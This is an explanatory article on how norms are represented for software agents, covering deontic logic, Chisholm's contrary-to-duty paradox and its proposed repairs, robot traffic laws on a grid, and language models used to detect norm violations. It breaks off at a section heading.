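# Representing norms for software agents: formal logic, its simplified test settings, and language models

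## Norms, software agents and two ways of reasoning about norms

In normative multi-agent systems, a field of artificial intelligence, researchers give groups of interacting programs norms, which are obligations, prohibitions and permissions like those people live under. They study how a program can work out which norms hold, detect violations, choose whether to comply, and punish offenders. They have mostly written norms as logical formulas, from which a program derives conclusions mechanically, and tested them in small simulated worlds. Since 2024, some have argued for instead describing the situation in ordinary English to a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), which then produces a judgement.

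### Agents and norms

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) describe an agent as a computer system, usually software, with four properties: it runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state; it exchanges messages with other agents; it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time; and it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. Elsewhere, they define an agent more briefly as a computer system situated in an environment and capable of autonomous action there to meet its design objectives. A multi-agent system consists of several agents acting in a shared environment.

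*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) uses a dictionary definition of a norm as "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". In this sense, a norm is a standard of expected behaviour, not a statistical average. It can be stated as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and often has a sanction behind it (a punishment for breaking it or a reward for keeping it). Some norms grow out of repeated behaviour and disappear when people stop following them, while others, such as laws, are laid down explicitly. Work on multi-agent systems usually deals with explicit norms, according to *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues.

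Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system together with normative systems. In such a system, agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the normative systems specify how, and how far, agents can change those norms. A robot whose code contains no action for dropping rubbish will never litter, but it has no explicitly represented norm against littering that anyone could look up, amend or break.

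### Why build an agent that can break a norm?

That robot has advantages. If violation is impossible, nobody has to watch for it or run a system of fines, and the other agents can treat the behaviour as certain when they plan. But someone must control either the environment or the code of every agent. Davidsson and Johansson, in work that Boella and colleagues summarise, found that the more open an artificial society is, the more it depends on the agents' owners and designers for norm-governed behaviour, while in a closed society the designer of the environment can ensure it.

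Once outsiders can bring their own agents into a system, violations will happen, and the system needs a way to describe them. Meyer and Wieringa complained in 1993 that specifications of computer systems tended to simply rule out illegal behaviour, which left open what should happen if it occurred anyway. Boella and colleagues conclude that norms are soft constraints, which a system has to monitor and enforce.

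Breaking a norm is sometimes the better choice. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their family. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe agents that weigh goals, norms and sanctions before choosing a plan, and that may violate a norm and accept the sanction.

Winikoff and colleagues show how this works for a commuter who must hold a ticket on public transport or pay a fine. Their agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, so each has beliefs, goals and a library of plans with conditions for their use. The programmer turns the norm into an extra goal with three plans under it. The first plan is to do nothing, which violates the norm and brings a likely fine and some loss of reputation. The second is to buy the ticket, which costs money and contributes to the public good. The third is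 for people to whom the norm does not apply. The agent picks a plan based on its preferences over these consequences, which can also lead it to drive or walk instead. An agent violates a norm "knowingly" only in the sense that the consequences of the violation enter the computation that picks the plan. A person still writes the norm, the plans and the list of consequences by hand.

### The parts of a norm, filled in for a park

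In their survey of earlier work in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) note that abstract models of norms usually separate a type, a triggering condition, a content, an expiry condition and a sanction. Winikoff and colleagues use a similar model, ADICO, which adds the addressee. Its parts are attributes (who), deontic (must, must not, may), aim, condition and "or else". A norm against littering in a park can be expressed in this scheme in at least two ways.

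| Part | As a prohibition | As an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Type | must not | must |
| Addressee | any visitor | any visitor |
| Triggering condition | being in the park | having rubbish in the park |
| Content | drop rubbish outside a bin | put the rubbish in a bin |
| Deadline | none; the norm lapses at the gate | before leaving the park |
| Sanction | a scolding, or a fine | a scolding, or a fine |

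The columns state different norms, though they look like paraphrases. A visitor who carries an empty cup home complies with the prohibition on the left but violates the obligation on the right. A monitoring program can report a violation of the prohibition as soon as a cup lands on the grass, but it must wait until the visitor leaves to report a violation of the obligation. Anyone who translates "no littering" into a formal notation has to make such choices, because the English phrase does not settle them.

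A third translation, "the park must not become dirty", is even harder for a program to follow because it forbids a condition instead of an action. An agent would have to compute in advance whether a course of action leads to that condition. Winikoff and colleagues say that BDI platforms do not offer this capability, and work around the problem by forbidding the action that causes the condition. They admit that the two prohibitions are not equivalent in theory.

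The sanction for breaking a norm usually contains another norm. "Or else pay a fine" obliges the offender to pay, and that obligation needs its own sanction. The chain continues until it reaches a punishment that someone can impose by force. There can also be norms about enforcing norms, called metanorms. For example, visitors apply a metanorm when they scold a bystander for letting a litterer off.

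### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its modern form dates from work by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and it supplies the field's basic notation. Three operators attach to a sentence *p*: O*p* (it is obligatory that *p*), P*p* (it is permitted that *p*) and F*p* (it is forbidden that *p*). One operator is enough to define the others, and the usual choice is O, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). With ¬ for "not", P*p* is short for ¬O¬*p* (there is no obligation to the contrary) and F*p* for O¬*p* (the contrary is obligatory). A fourth status, omissible, is ¬O*p* (one may leave it undone), and together the four form a square of opposition.

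| Obligatory: O*p* | Forbidden (impermissible): O¬*p* |
|---|---|
| **Permissible: ¬O¬*p*** | **Omissible: ¬O*p*** |

Each status in the top row implies the one below it, so whatever is obligatory is permissible, and whatever is forbidden is omissible. Diagonal opposites are contradictories, so exactly one of each pair holds. The top two can't both hold, and at least one of the bottom two must. Let *d* stand for "Emma drops her cup on the grass" and *s* for "Emma sits on the bench". Under the park norm, *d* is forbidden and hence omissible, while ¬*d* is obligatory and hence permissible. *s* is both permissible and omissible, which logicians call optional. Every sentence is therefore exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden.

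The whole square depends on the assumption that obligations never conflict, written ¬(O*p* & O¬*p*). Suppose one sign requires visitors to stand glass bottles beside the bin for collection and another forbids leaving anything outside it. Then the same act is both obligatory and forbidden, and the square fails. Standard deontic logic, the basic system built on these operators, includes the no-conflict assumption among its axioms. It also has a different problem with duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty.

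O*p* does not imply *p*, because people break obligations. Violation detection means finding the cases where they do. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a test based on a knowledge base, the facts and rules from which a program draws conclusions. A prohibition F*p* is violated if *p* follows from the knowledge base. An obligation O*p* is violated if its triggering condition follows and *p* does not. To find that Emma violated the prohibition, the program needs proof that she dropped the cup. Under the obligation, once it is triggered, a lack of proof that she used the bin is enough, so if she used it but the camera missed it, the program still reports a violation.

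### The same norm in a prompt

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To apply the park norm, a user types a prompt that states the norm (visitors must not drop litter in the park), describes what Emma did, and asks whether anyone broke the norm. Software splits the prompt into tokens and converts them to numbers. The network computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software selects one and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Nobody has defined a symbol for dropping or listed what counts as rubbish, so any connection the model makes between "tossed her cup" and littering comes from patterns in the training text. The model can also produce a justification, but it generates this token by token, as it does the verdict, and the result is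 not a proof that someone could check line by line.

The prompt need not state the norm. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave models a short story in which Emma throws an empty cup into a park bin and James, watching from a bench, makes a gesture of praise. They asked eight questions, the first of which was what the norm is. Answering it requires norm identification, which means working out which norms exist or apply. A program that can only apply the formulas in its knowledge base cannot do this.

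Some encoding work remains even when norms are written in English. He and colleagues listed their norms in plain sentences, but after several rounds of trial they also had to tell the models where everyone was at the start, that nobody else was in the house, and that events not mentioned in the story had not happened. Logicians call this last stipulation a closed-world assumption.

A language model by itself is also not an agent. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) points out that it lacks a persistent state of knowledge and an explicit model of actions. Other software has to supply the observations and turn the model's text output into actions in the world.

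### The claim, and what "simplified" might mean

Chowdhury and colleagues write that existing research uses symbolic approaches such as formal logic "whose application is limited to simplified environments". They add that people must encode the norms manually, and that logical methods often struggle with scale and with changing real-world settings. They consider multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, a promising way to identify and reason about norms in a wide variety of complex social situations. Two years earlier, He and colleagues had been more cautious, writing that studies were "often" limited to simple domains, that no standard notation had emerged, and that symbolic reasoning "may" lack extensibility and robustness. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) called symbolic reasoning brittle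 and proposed building agents around language models.

Savarimuthu is an author of all three papers, so this is one group's diagnosis, not a survey of the field's opinion. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) still describes deontic logics as the principal tool for formalising norms, so logic has not been abandoned. The claim is also ambiguous. It can mean that researchers have mostly tested symbolic methods in small worlds, or that the methods can work only there. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first is only weak evidence for it. Savarimuthu and colleagues left a comparison with logic-based approaches to future work, and Chowdhury and colleagues compared models only with human answers.

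"Simplified" can mean at least four things, and a setting can be simple in one way and not in another.

The agents may have only a few possible actions. If Emma can only enter, drop an item, bin it and leave, a programmer can list everything she might do. Real visitors might also bury the item, hand it to a child or feed it to ducks, so their actions are harder to list.

A symbolic program's vocabulary may be fixed. The program applies the predicate "litter" according to its rules, and somebody decided beforehand whether an apple core under a hedge counts as litter. Ordinary and legal words, however, have what philosophers of law call open texture, meaning that their application to unforeseen cases is not settled in advance. Connecting what a camera records to the right word is a further problem, known as grounding.

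Many simulations assume complete observation, with each event arriving as a true, labelled fact. The 2026 doxastic logic ("doxastic" means concerning belief) drops part of this assumption and lets the application of a norm depend on what agents believe. However, its obligations and prohibitions apply only to atomic sentences, which contain no "and", "or" or "not".

Agents in simplified test settings may know the norms in advance, which Savarimuthu and colleagues consider unrealistic in open systems where norms change. In theory, language models are most promising for this problem, but one recent result counts against them. *Reading the Room* (2026) put language-model agents in a debating community with invented norms about who gets to take part, so that training text could not supply the answers. The agents copied both the enforced rules and other members' meaningless habits, and continued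 to do so when the experimenters penalised the unnecessary imitation. A model that identifies the norm against littering may be drawing on thousands of texts about litter, which would be less useful in a community whose rules nobody has written about.

### Five questions to put to any case

Experiments on the two approaches have such different set-ups that their main scores cannot be compared directly. Asking the same five questions about each case shows how the set-ups differ.

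1. Who writes the norms? It may be a programmer with a formula, a researcher with an English sentence, or no one, if the system has to infer the norm from behaviour.
2. How do events reach the reasoner? "Emma dropped the cup" as a ready-made fact has already solved most of the problem that a photograph of Emma poses.
3. How closed is the setting? This takes in the four kinds of simplicity above, and it applies to language models as well. A hundred-word story is also a small world, whose author has left out nearly everything that doesn't bear on the norm.
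4. What counts as a right answer? For a logical system it is normally whatever follows from the rules, even if the rules capture the norm badly. Studies of language models tend to use human judgement, and then it matters how many people judged and how far they agreed.
5. What is guaranteed? A sound solver (a program that derives answers from formal rules and facts) never returns a conclusion that its premises do not support, though it gives no assurance that the premises describe the park. A language model's accuracy on a set of test stories is a measured frequency, and it carries over to new stories only so far as they resemble the old ones.

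## Chisholm's four sentences: logic when a duty is broken

Standard deontic logic (SDL) works well when everyone does what they should, but it has trouble with duties, such as paying a fine or apologising, that arise once someone has broken a norm. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm used four short English sentences to show that SDL cannot represent them properly. Logicians have since proposed many repairs but have not agreed on one.

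### The standard system

SDL adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic, together with two axioms and a rule:

- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory too.
- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. This is the no-conflict assumption behind the square of opposition.
- **Necessitation:** if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

The arrow is the material conditional of propositional logic, so *p* → *q* is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. It is true in every other case, even if *p* and *q* are unrelated.

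Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory. It implies, for example, that Emma ought to drop her cup or not drop it, which is odd but harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as a convenience that few people have defended on its merits. Combined with K, necessitation also implies that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory. Logicians call this principle inheritance, and it causes serious problems later. If *p* → *q* is a theorem, then O(*p* → *q*) is a theorem by necessitation, and O*p* → O*q* follows by K.

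Logicians usually interpret the formulas using possible worlds. Each world has at least one ideal alternative, a world where everything goes as the first world's norms require. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all the ideal alternatives, and P*p* is true if it holds in at least one. D is valid because every world has an ideal alternative, and *p* and ¬*p* cannot both hold in it. The actual world need not be among the ideal ones, so people can break obligations.

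SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. A world where Emma litters and pays the fine is non-ideal, and so is a world where she litters and runs away. SDL cannot rank one above the other, but a contrary-to-duty norm depends on such a ranking.

### The contradiction

Chisholm's example concerns a man called Jones. Let *g* stand for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation is:

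1. It ought to be that Jones goes. O*g*
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. O(*g* → *t*)
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. ¬*g* → O¬*t*
4. He doesn't go. ¬*g*

Nothing about the English seems contradictory. Jones is simply a man who lets his neighbours down, and who shouldn't make matters worse by raising their hopes. But in SDL the derivation runs as follows:

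5. O*g* → O*t*, from 2 by K.
6. O*t*, from 1 and 5.
7. O¬*t*, from 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬*t*, from 6 by D.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Lines 5 and 6 derive one obligation from another (deontic detachment), while line 7 derives an obligation from a fact (factual detachment). SDL allows both, and here they produce conflicting obligations.

The natural response is to blame the translation, since sentences 2 and 3 look alike in English but their formulas have O in different places. There are two ways to make the formulas match.

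| Translation | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | contradiction |
| O outside in both | O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | 3 follows from 1 |
| O inside in both | *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | 2 follows from 4 |

Both alternatives are consistent, but each makes one of the four sentences redundant. With O outside, the problem is that a material conditional is true whenever its if-part is false. If *g* is true, then so is "¬*g* → ¬*t*", and by inheritance O*g* implies O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). By the same reasoning, O*g* implies O(¬*g* → *t*), and also that it ought to be that if Jones stays at home he burns down the neighbours' barn. A formula that sentence 1 implies along with its opposite can't be what sentence 3 means. With O inside, the fact that Jones stays at home is enough to make "*g* → O*t*" true, whatever one puts in place of *t*.

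Dropping axiom D does not help much either. Without it, O*t* and O¬*t* can both hold, but together they still imply O*r* for any *r* by K and necessitation, so everything becomes obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* adds that the four sentences don't seem to describe a dilemma. Another problem, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity, survives several of the more careful repairs. From O*g* and O¬*t*, a normal deontic logic yields O(*g* & ¬*t*), so Jones ought to go and also not say he is coming. The encyclopedia gives a stranger example, in which you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it.

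### Why an agent needs these norms

Emma's park has the same structure. Visitors ought not to drop litter. It ought to be that those who don't drop litter pay no fine. Those who do drop it ought to pay. Emma drops her cup. If a programmer enters these sentences in their literal form into a reasoner for SDL, it derives both that Emma ought to pay and that she ought not to. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the reasoner can then derive every other formula, so it fails at the first offence, when it is needed.

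Contrary-to-duty reasoning has uses in computing besides sanctions, and McNamara and Prakken list some in *Introduction*, an overview from the end of the 1990s. A library database has the constraint that readers return books within three weeks, and it has to go on working when they don't. Designers of fault-tolerant systems, which must keep running when parts of them fail, have used deontic logic to specify the corrective action for a component that misbehaves. The "or else" in the ticket norm for commuters is also a contrary-to-duty obligation, as is each further penalty that backs it up.

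### Conditional obligation as a primitive

The oldest family of repairs expresses "if *p*, then *q* ought to be" with a single two-place operator, O(*q* | *p*), modelled on conditional probability, instead of combining an arrow with an O. Plain O*q* becomes short for O(*q* | ⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth and so always holds. Logics of this kind are called dyadic.

Bengt Hansson gave the operator a meaning in 1969 by ranking worlds from better to worse: O(*q* | *p*) is true if the best of the worlds where *p* holds are all worlds where *q* holds. For Jones there are four kinds of world to rank. Put "goes and tells" at the top, "stays and doesn't tell" second, and the other two below. Then:

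- O(*g* | ⊤) is true, because in the best worlds overall he goes.
- O(*t* | *g*) is true, because in the best worlds where he goes, he tells.
- O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) is true, because in the best worlds where he stays at home, he doesn't tell.

Adding the fact ¬*g* creates no contradiction. The sentences are also independent. If we swap the two kinds of stay-at-home world, the third sentence becomes false while the first two stay true.

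The drawback is that Jones gets no useful instruction. The best worlds overall are still those in which he goes and tells, so O*t* holds. The logic no longer allows factual detachment, the step from O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) and ¬*g* to O¬*t*. Restoring that step without restriction makes both O*t* and O¬*t* follow, and the paradox returns. An agent that has just broken a norm would have a well-formed conditional about its situation but no way to act on it.

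Many defenders of dyadic logic therefore allow a restricted version, in which the obligation detaches only once the condition is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. This works for a littering fine, since Emma can't undo dropping the cup, even if she picks it up. It doesn't quite work for Jones because, as McNamara and Prakken point out, he may have decided to stay at home while there is still time to go, so the condition isn't yet settled. José Carmo and Andrew Jones accordingly widened "settled" to include what the agent has decided, and distinguished an ideal obligation to go and tell from an actual obligation not to tell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, because a man who intends to break a promise would lose the action-guiding duty to keep it, though he could still change his mind.

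Timing does not help with a variant that James Forrester published in 1984. In Forrester's example, Smith ought not to kill his mother; if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently; and he does kill her. In SDL it follows that he ought to kill her gently. Since killing her gently implies killing her, by inheritance he ought to kill her. The violation and the second-best conduct are the same act, so they cannot be assigned to different times.

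Dyadic logic also has to reject the plausible-looking rule that derives O(*q* | *p* & *r*) from O(*q* | *p*). In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know there is poison in it. Logicians have disagreed from the start about which of the remaining rules to keep, and McNamara and Prakken report that no basic dyadic system has gained the status that SDL has. Van der Torre and Tan show that contrary-to-duty paradoxes recur in dyadic logics.

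### Norms as pairs

From 2000 onwards, David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed a different approach, input/output logic. A norm such as "keep off the grass" is arguably neither true nor false, so it is odd to treat it as a formula with a truth value. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) give this as one reason for their approach, which represents a norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that *x* is obligatory given *a*. Jones's three norms are (⊤, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*). The logic takes the facts as input and gives the obligations as output.

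In the simplest version, the computation takes the facts and everything that follows from them, finds every pair whose first member is in that set, and collects the second members. The output is everything that follows from those second members. A stronger version also feeds the output back in as input. If nothing is known about what Jones does, the pair (⊤, *g*) applies and gives *g*. The stronger version then uses *g* as input, so the second pair applies and gives *t*. Jones therefore ought to go and ought to tell, as expected.

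When the fact ¬*g* is added, the first pair still applies and so does the third, which gives *g* and ¬*t*. Feeding *g* back as input gives *t*, so the output contains both *t* and ¬*t*. To deal with this, Makinson and van der Torre impose a consistency constraint, which considers only the largest subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Any subset that contains (⊤, *g*) outputs *g*, which contradicts ¬*g*, so the only largest subset consists of (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*). With the input ¬*g*, its output is ¬*t* and what follows from it. Jones therefore ought not to tell them he is coming, and the pragmatic oddity is also gone.

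The violation is gone because the duty to go is no longer in the output. A program that has to record Jones's violation must find it another way, for instance by comparing the facts with the output before the constraint is applied. Parent and van der Torre (2015), in *Constrained I/O logics*, name dilemmas, where norms conflict outright, as the second reason for constraints. The two park signs about glass bottles, for example, give two largest consistent subsets with opposite outputs. The designer then has to decide whether an obligation counts if it is in either output or only if it is in both, because the norms don't settle that.

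The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions another drawback, which matters for agents that reason about each other. Obligations in this framework are outputs of a procedure, so it's unclear how to put them inside larger sentences, such as "Emma believes that she ought to pay". Software was also slow to arrive. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) translates the output problem into a form that standard satisfiability solvers can handle, for eight output operations and sixteen constrained set-ups (some of them equivalent). To Steen's knowledge, this is the first automated procedure that computes the output for both the constrained and the unconstrained logics, and it came about 25 years after Makinson and van der Torre's first paper.

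### Rules with exceptions and priorities

The third approach treats detachment as provisional. Donald Nute argued in 1997 that deontic detachment holds by default. From "Jones ought to go", we can conclude that he ought to tell, unless there is evidence that he has broken the duty to go. Logics in which new information can cancel an old conclusion are called defeasible or non-monotonic. Guido Governatori and others have developed deontic versions for legal reasoning, in which a programmer writes rules and a priority relation that determines which rule applies when two conflict.

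Three rules can represent Jones's case. The first gives the duty to go. The second gives the duty to tell once the duty to go is established, and the third gives the duty not to tell if he stays at home. Given the fact ¬*g*, the second and third rules conflict. The programmer has ranked the third above the second, so it overrides the second and the program concludes that Jones ought not to tell. The duty to go still stands, because a contrary fact violates an obligation rather than refuting it, so the program can also report the violation. Without the ranking, a cautious program draws no conclusion about telling. Governatori and Antonino Rotolo also introduced a connective for chains of the form "don't litter; failing that, pay the fine; failing that, …", in which each later duty comes into force only when someone has broken the earlier ones.

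This is probably the repair closest to how lawyers talk, but somebody has to supply the priorities, and a wrong ranking gives wrong verdicts without producing a contradiction that would reveal the mistake. The pragmatic oddity also returns in a mild form, since the duty to go and the duty not to say so now both hold. The Internet Encyclopedia raises a subtler objection to a related proposal by Daniel Bonevac, which is that violating a norm differs from defeating it. An ambulance driver who runs a red light falls under an exception and has done nothing wrong. Jones has no such excuse, but the same mechanism handles the ambulance case and removes his duty to tell.

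For the single fact that Jones stays at home, the different logics return different obligations:

| Logic | Duty to go | Telling the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SDL, literal translation | yes | both obligatory and forbidden |
| Dyadic, best worlds, unrestricted facts don't detach | yes | obligatory |
| Input/output, constrained | not in the output | forbidden |
| Defeasible, third rule ranked above second | yes | forbidden |

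A solver can be sound for any one of these logics, so whoever chooses the logic partly determines the solver's answer.

### Letters, burning and permission

Two smaller puzzles concern the word "or". The Danish philosopher Alf Ross published the first in 1941. Suppose you ought to mail a letter, O*m*. Since *m* implies "*m* or *b*", inheritance gives O(*m* ∨ *b*), meaning that you ought to mail the letter or burn it. A person who burns the letter has then fulfilled an obligation, which sounds wrong. Some logicians think the inference is valid and only sounds odd because nobody who knows the stronger claim would bother to state the weaker one. Others reject inheritance. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (2023) describes an input/output logic whose output isn't closed under logical consequence, which blocks the step in general. In practice, a monitoring program might count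 the derived obligation as a separate norm and give Emma credit for satisfying it.

The second puzzle is free choice permission. "You may sit on the bench or on the grass" normally lets the visitor pick either. In SDL, P(*p* ∨ *q*) guarantees only that at least one of them is permitted. If we added a rule that lets one infer both P*p* and P*q*, permitting any one act would permit every act. For example, if Emma may sit on the bench, then by SDL she may sit on the bench or drop litter, and by the new rule she may drop litter. Researchers have since tested language models on both kinds of inference to see whether the models reason as people do or as SDL does.

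### What logicians still dispute

*Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) reports on a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It describes a "whole plethora of formal methods" for contrary-to-duty reasoning and conflicts, and says it is widely held that norms have exceptions and priorities. In one talk, Governatori questioned the paradox itself. He presented a version of Chisholm's sentences that is logically equivalent to the original and argued that it does not sound consistent in ordinary language. If he is right, then consistency, the first requirement everyone has set for a repair, may be the wrong one, at least for a logic meant for law.

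At the same seminar, Xavier Parent backed the preference-based dyadic approach, saying it resolves the paradox, and offered a proof system for it in which a user could see why they ought to do something. In a second talk, Governatori argued against replacing deontic logic with linear temporal logic, a logic of what happens over time. He said linear temporal logic either can't express some aspects of obligation or gives results that contradict the expected legal outcome. Other participants worked on tools that can support several rival logics at once.

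Work on the problem has continued since. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats obligations as constraints that other conditions can pre-empt, in a rule language called answer set programming, and presents this as simpler than the "complex solutions" of the previous fifty years. In *Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic*, Li, Yu and van der Torre weaken the rule that turns "Jones ought to go" into "if Jones doesn't go, he ought to go". They claim that the resulting logic handles some contrary-to-duty cases better than the constrained version does. Carmo and Jones proposed their logic in 1997, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen published a conflict between some of its semantic conditions in 2017, and Carmo and Jones published a revision in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) addresses the same problem.

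Most people who build systems have not waited for an agreed deontic logic. They pick or invent a rule notation that handles the violations they expect in one application, which is at least part of the reason the field has no standard notation for norms. McNamara and Prakken found very few applications of deontic logic in AI and law. They suggested that researchers there preferred ordinary first-order tools because deontic logic had little tradition of computation, and because many legal concepts, such as "vehicle" or "negligent", aren't plainly about obligation.

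## Robots and cars on a grid: norms as restrictions on movement

One way to represent norms without deontic logic is to list, for each action, the states in which agents must not take it. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz used this notation in the 1990s to design traffic rules for mobile robots, and other researchers have since written programs that produce such rules from simulated collisions.

### Social laws

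In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford planned to put about 100 mobile robots in one building, with members of the department programming them individually. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for a way to prevent conflicts between such robots. A single programmer controlling every robot would have to foresee all their interactions, and might have to reprogram them whenever somebody added another. Robots that resolved conflicts as they arose, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller, might have to do so at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a compromise, the social law. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

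A constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*), where *a* is an action and *φ* is a sentence that is true in some states and false in others. The constraint forbids *a* in every state where *φ* is true. For example, the constraint (move left, "the robot is in an odd row") forbids robots from moving left in odd rows. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.

Stricter laws make the results of an action more predictable, because the other robots can do less to interfere. They also leave each robot fewer actions to plan with. A law against all movement would prevent every collision but make the robots useless. To define the right balance, Shoham and Tennenholtz mark some states as focal, meaning that agents may need to travel between them. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that will take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents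 do within the law.

This model cannot represent violations. When the law forbids an action in some state, the function that gives the action's possible results returns the empty set, so a robot that breaks the law has no next state. Meyer and Wieringa's criticism of specifications that rule out illegal behaviour applies fully here. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law, and leave open how vulnerable the society would be to rogue agents.

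### Why a useful law is hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a program can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Their proof shows that a fast way to find laws would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a well-known hard puzzle. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not-*z*", and the solver must make each letter true or false so that every clause is true. The proof turns this into a problem about laws by giving an agent a row of states, one for each clause and one at the end. The agent has one action for each letter and one for its negation. In the state for "*x* or *y* or not-*z*", the action *x* moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the action not-*x*. Likewise, *y* works only if the law forbids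 not-*y*, and not-*z* only if it forbids *z*.

The agent must be able to get from the first state to the last. The action *x* can help only if the law allows *x* and forbids not-*x*, which amounts to making *x* true. But a later clause may contain not-*x*, and the agent then needs another way past that clause. A useful law exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A prohibition that helps in one state can block the way in another, so a designer can't choose the prohibitions for each state separately.

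The result concerns the worst case, and a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify easier cases. In one, an agent's state divides into components, such as location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. The search then takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number multiplies with every new component. An agent with 20 yes-or-no components has more than a million states.

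Designing a law can be hard even when plans are short. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that assigns each factory its own day contains six bans, but three are enough, because only one factory needs to be kept from dumping each day. In general, a law works if it bans at least one action from every harmful combination. Finding the smallest such set of bans is NP-hard even when the agents act only once, though fast algorithms can find an approximately smallest set. In the earlier work that Shi and Naumov survey, the complexity of designing laws ranges from NP-complete to beyond exponential time, depending on the model. Learning norms from examples is similarly hard. *What if Pinocchio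 Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reports that finding even one conditional norm that correctly classifies a set of recorded behaviours is NP-complete.

### Two traffic laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote the laws for their robots by hand. The robots move on a grid of *n* by *n* points, which could represent the aisles of a supermarket or a warehouse. In each time unit, a robot either moves to a neighbouring point or stays put, and the first move after a stop takes *c* units instead of one. Two robots collide if they are on the same point at the same time. The robots receive destinations at random times.

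Traffic Law 1 is for robots that can't sense one another. It sends them all along a single loop that snakes through every point of the grid. They never collide, but a robot may have to travel almost the whole loop to reach the point next to it. On a 100-by-100 grid, that takes nearly 10,000 steps.

Traffic Law 2 assumes that each robot can detect others one point away, and that the number of robots, *m*, grows no faster than the square root of *n*. It lays a coarser grid of main roads over the original one, with blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* points. Its main rules are:

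1. On the main roads, odd rows run right and even rows run left. Odd columns run down and even columns run up.
2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
3. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times, *k*, before it leaves the main roads.
4. Inside a block, every robot enters at the same point and moves along the lowest row. When it reaches the end of the row, or finds another robot in front, it stops and waits for 2*n* + *ckm* time units. It then takes exactly 4*m* − 2 steps to a fixed point near the exit, passing through its destination on the way.

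Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that the law might seem strange, but the guarantees depend on the fourth rule. The wait gives other robots time to reach their goals, and the fixed number of steps keeps robots that entered the block earlier ahead of those that entered later.

They prove that no collisions occur, and that a robot which could reach its destination alone in *t* time units can reach it under the law in *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*). The last term covers delays that become negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. A journey of *n* steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. Short journeys are delayed proportionally more. With *n* = 100, a trip of ten steps takes about 210 time units, not counting the smaller delays. Waiting uses no energy, however, so on long journeys the robots use hardly more energy than they would alone. If restarting is easy, the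 designer can drop the long wait, and a journey takes only about *ct* units. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that accelerate well might be more valuable than a sophisticated communication scheme.

### Norms generated from collisions

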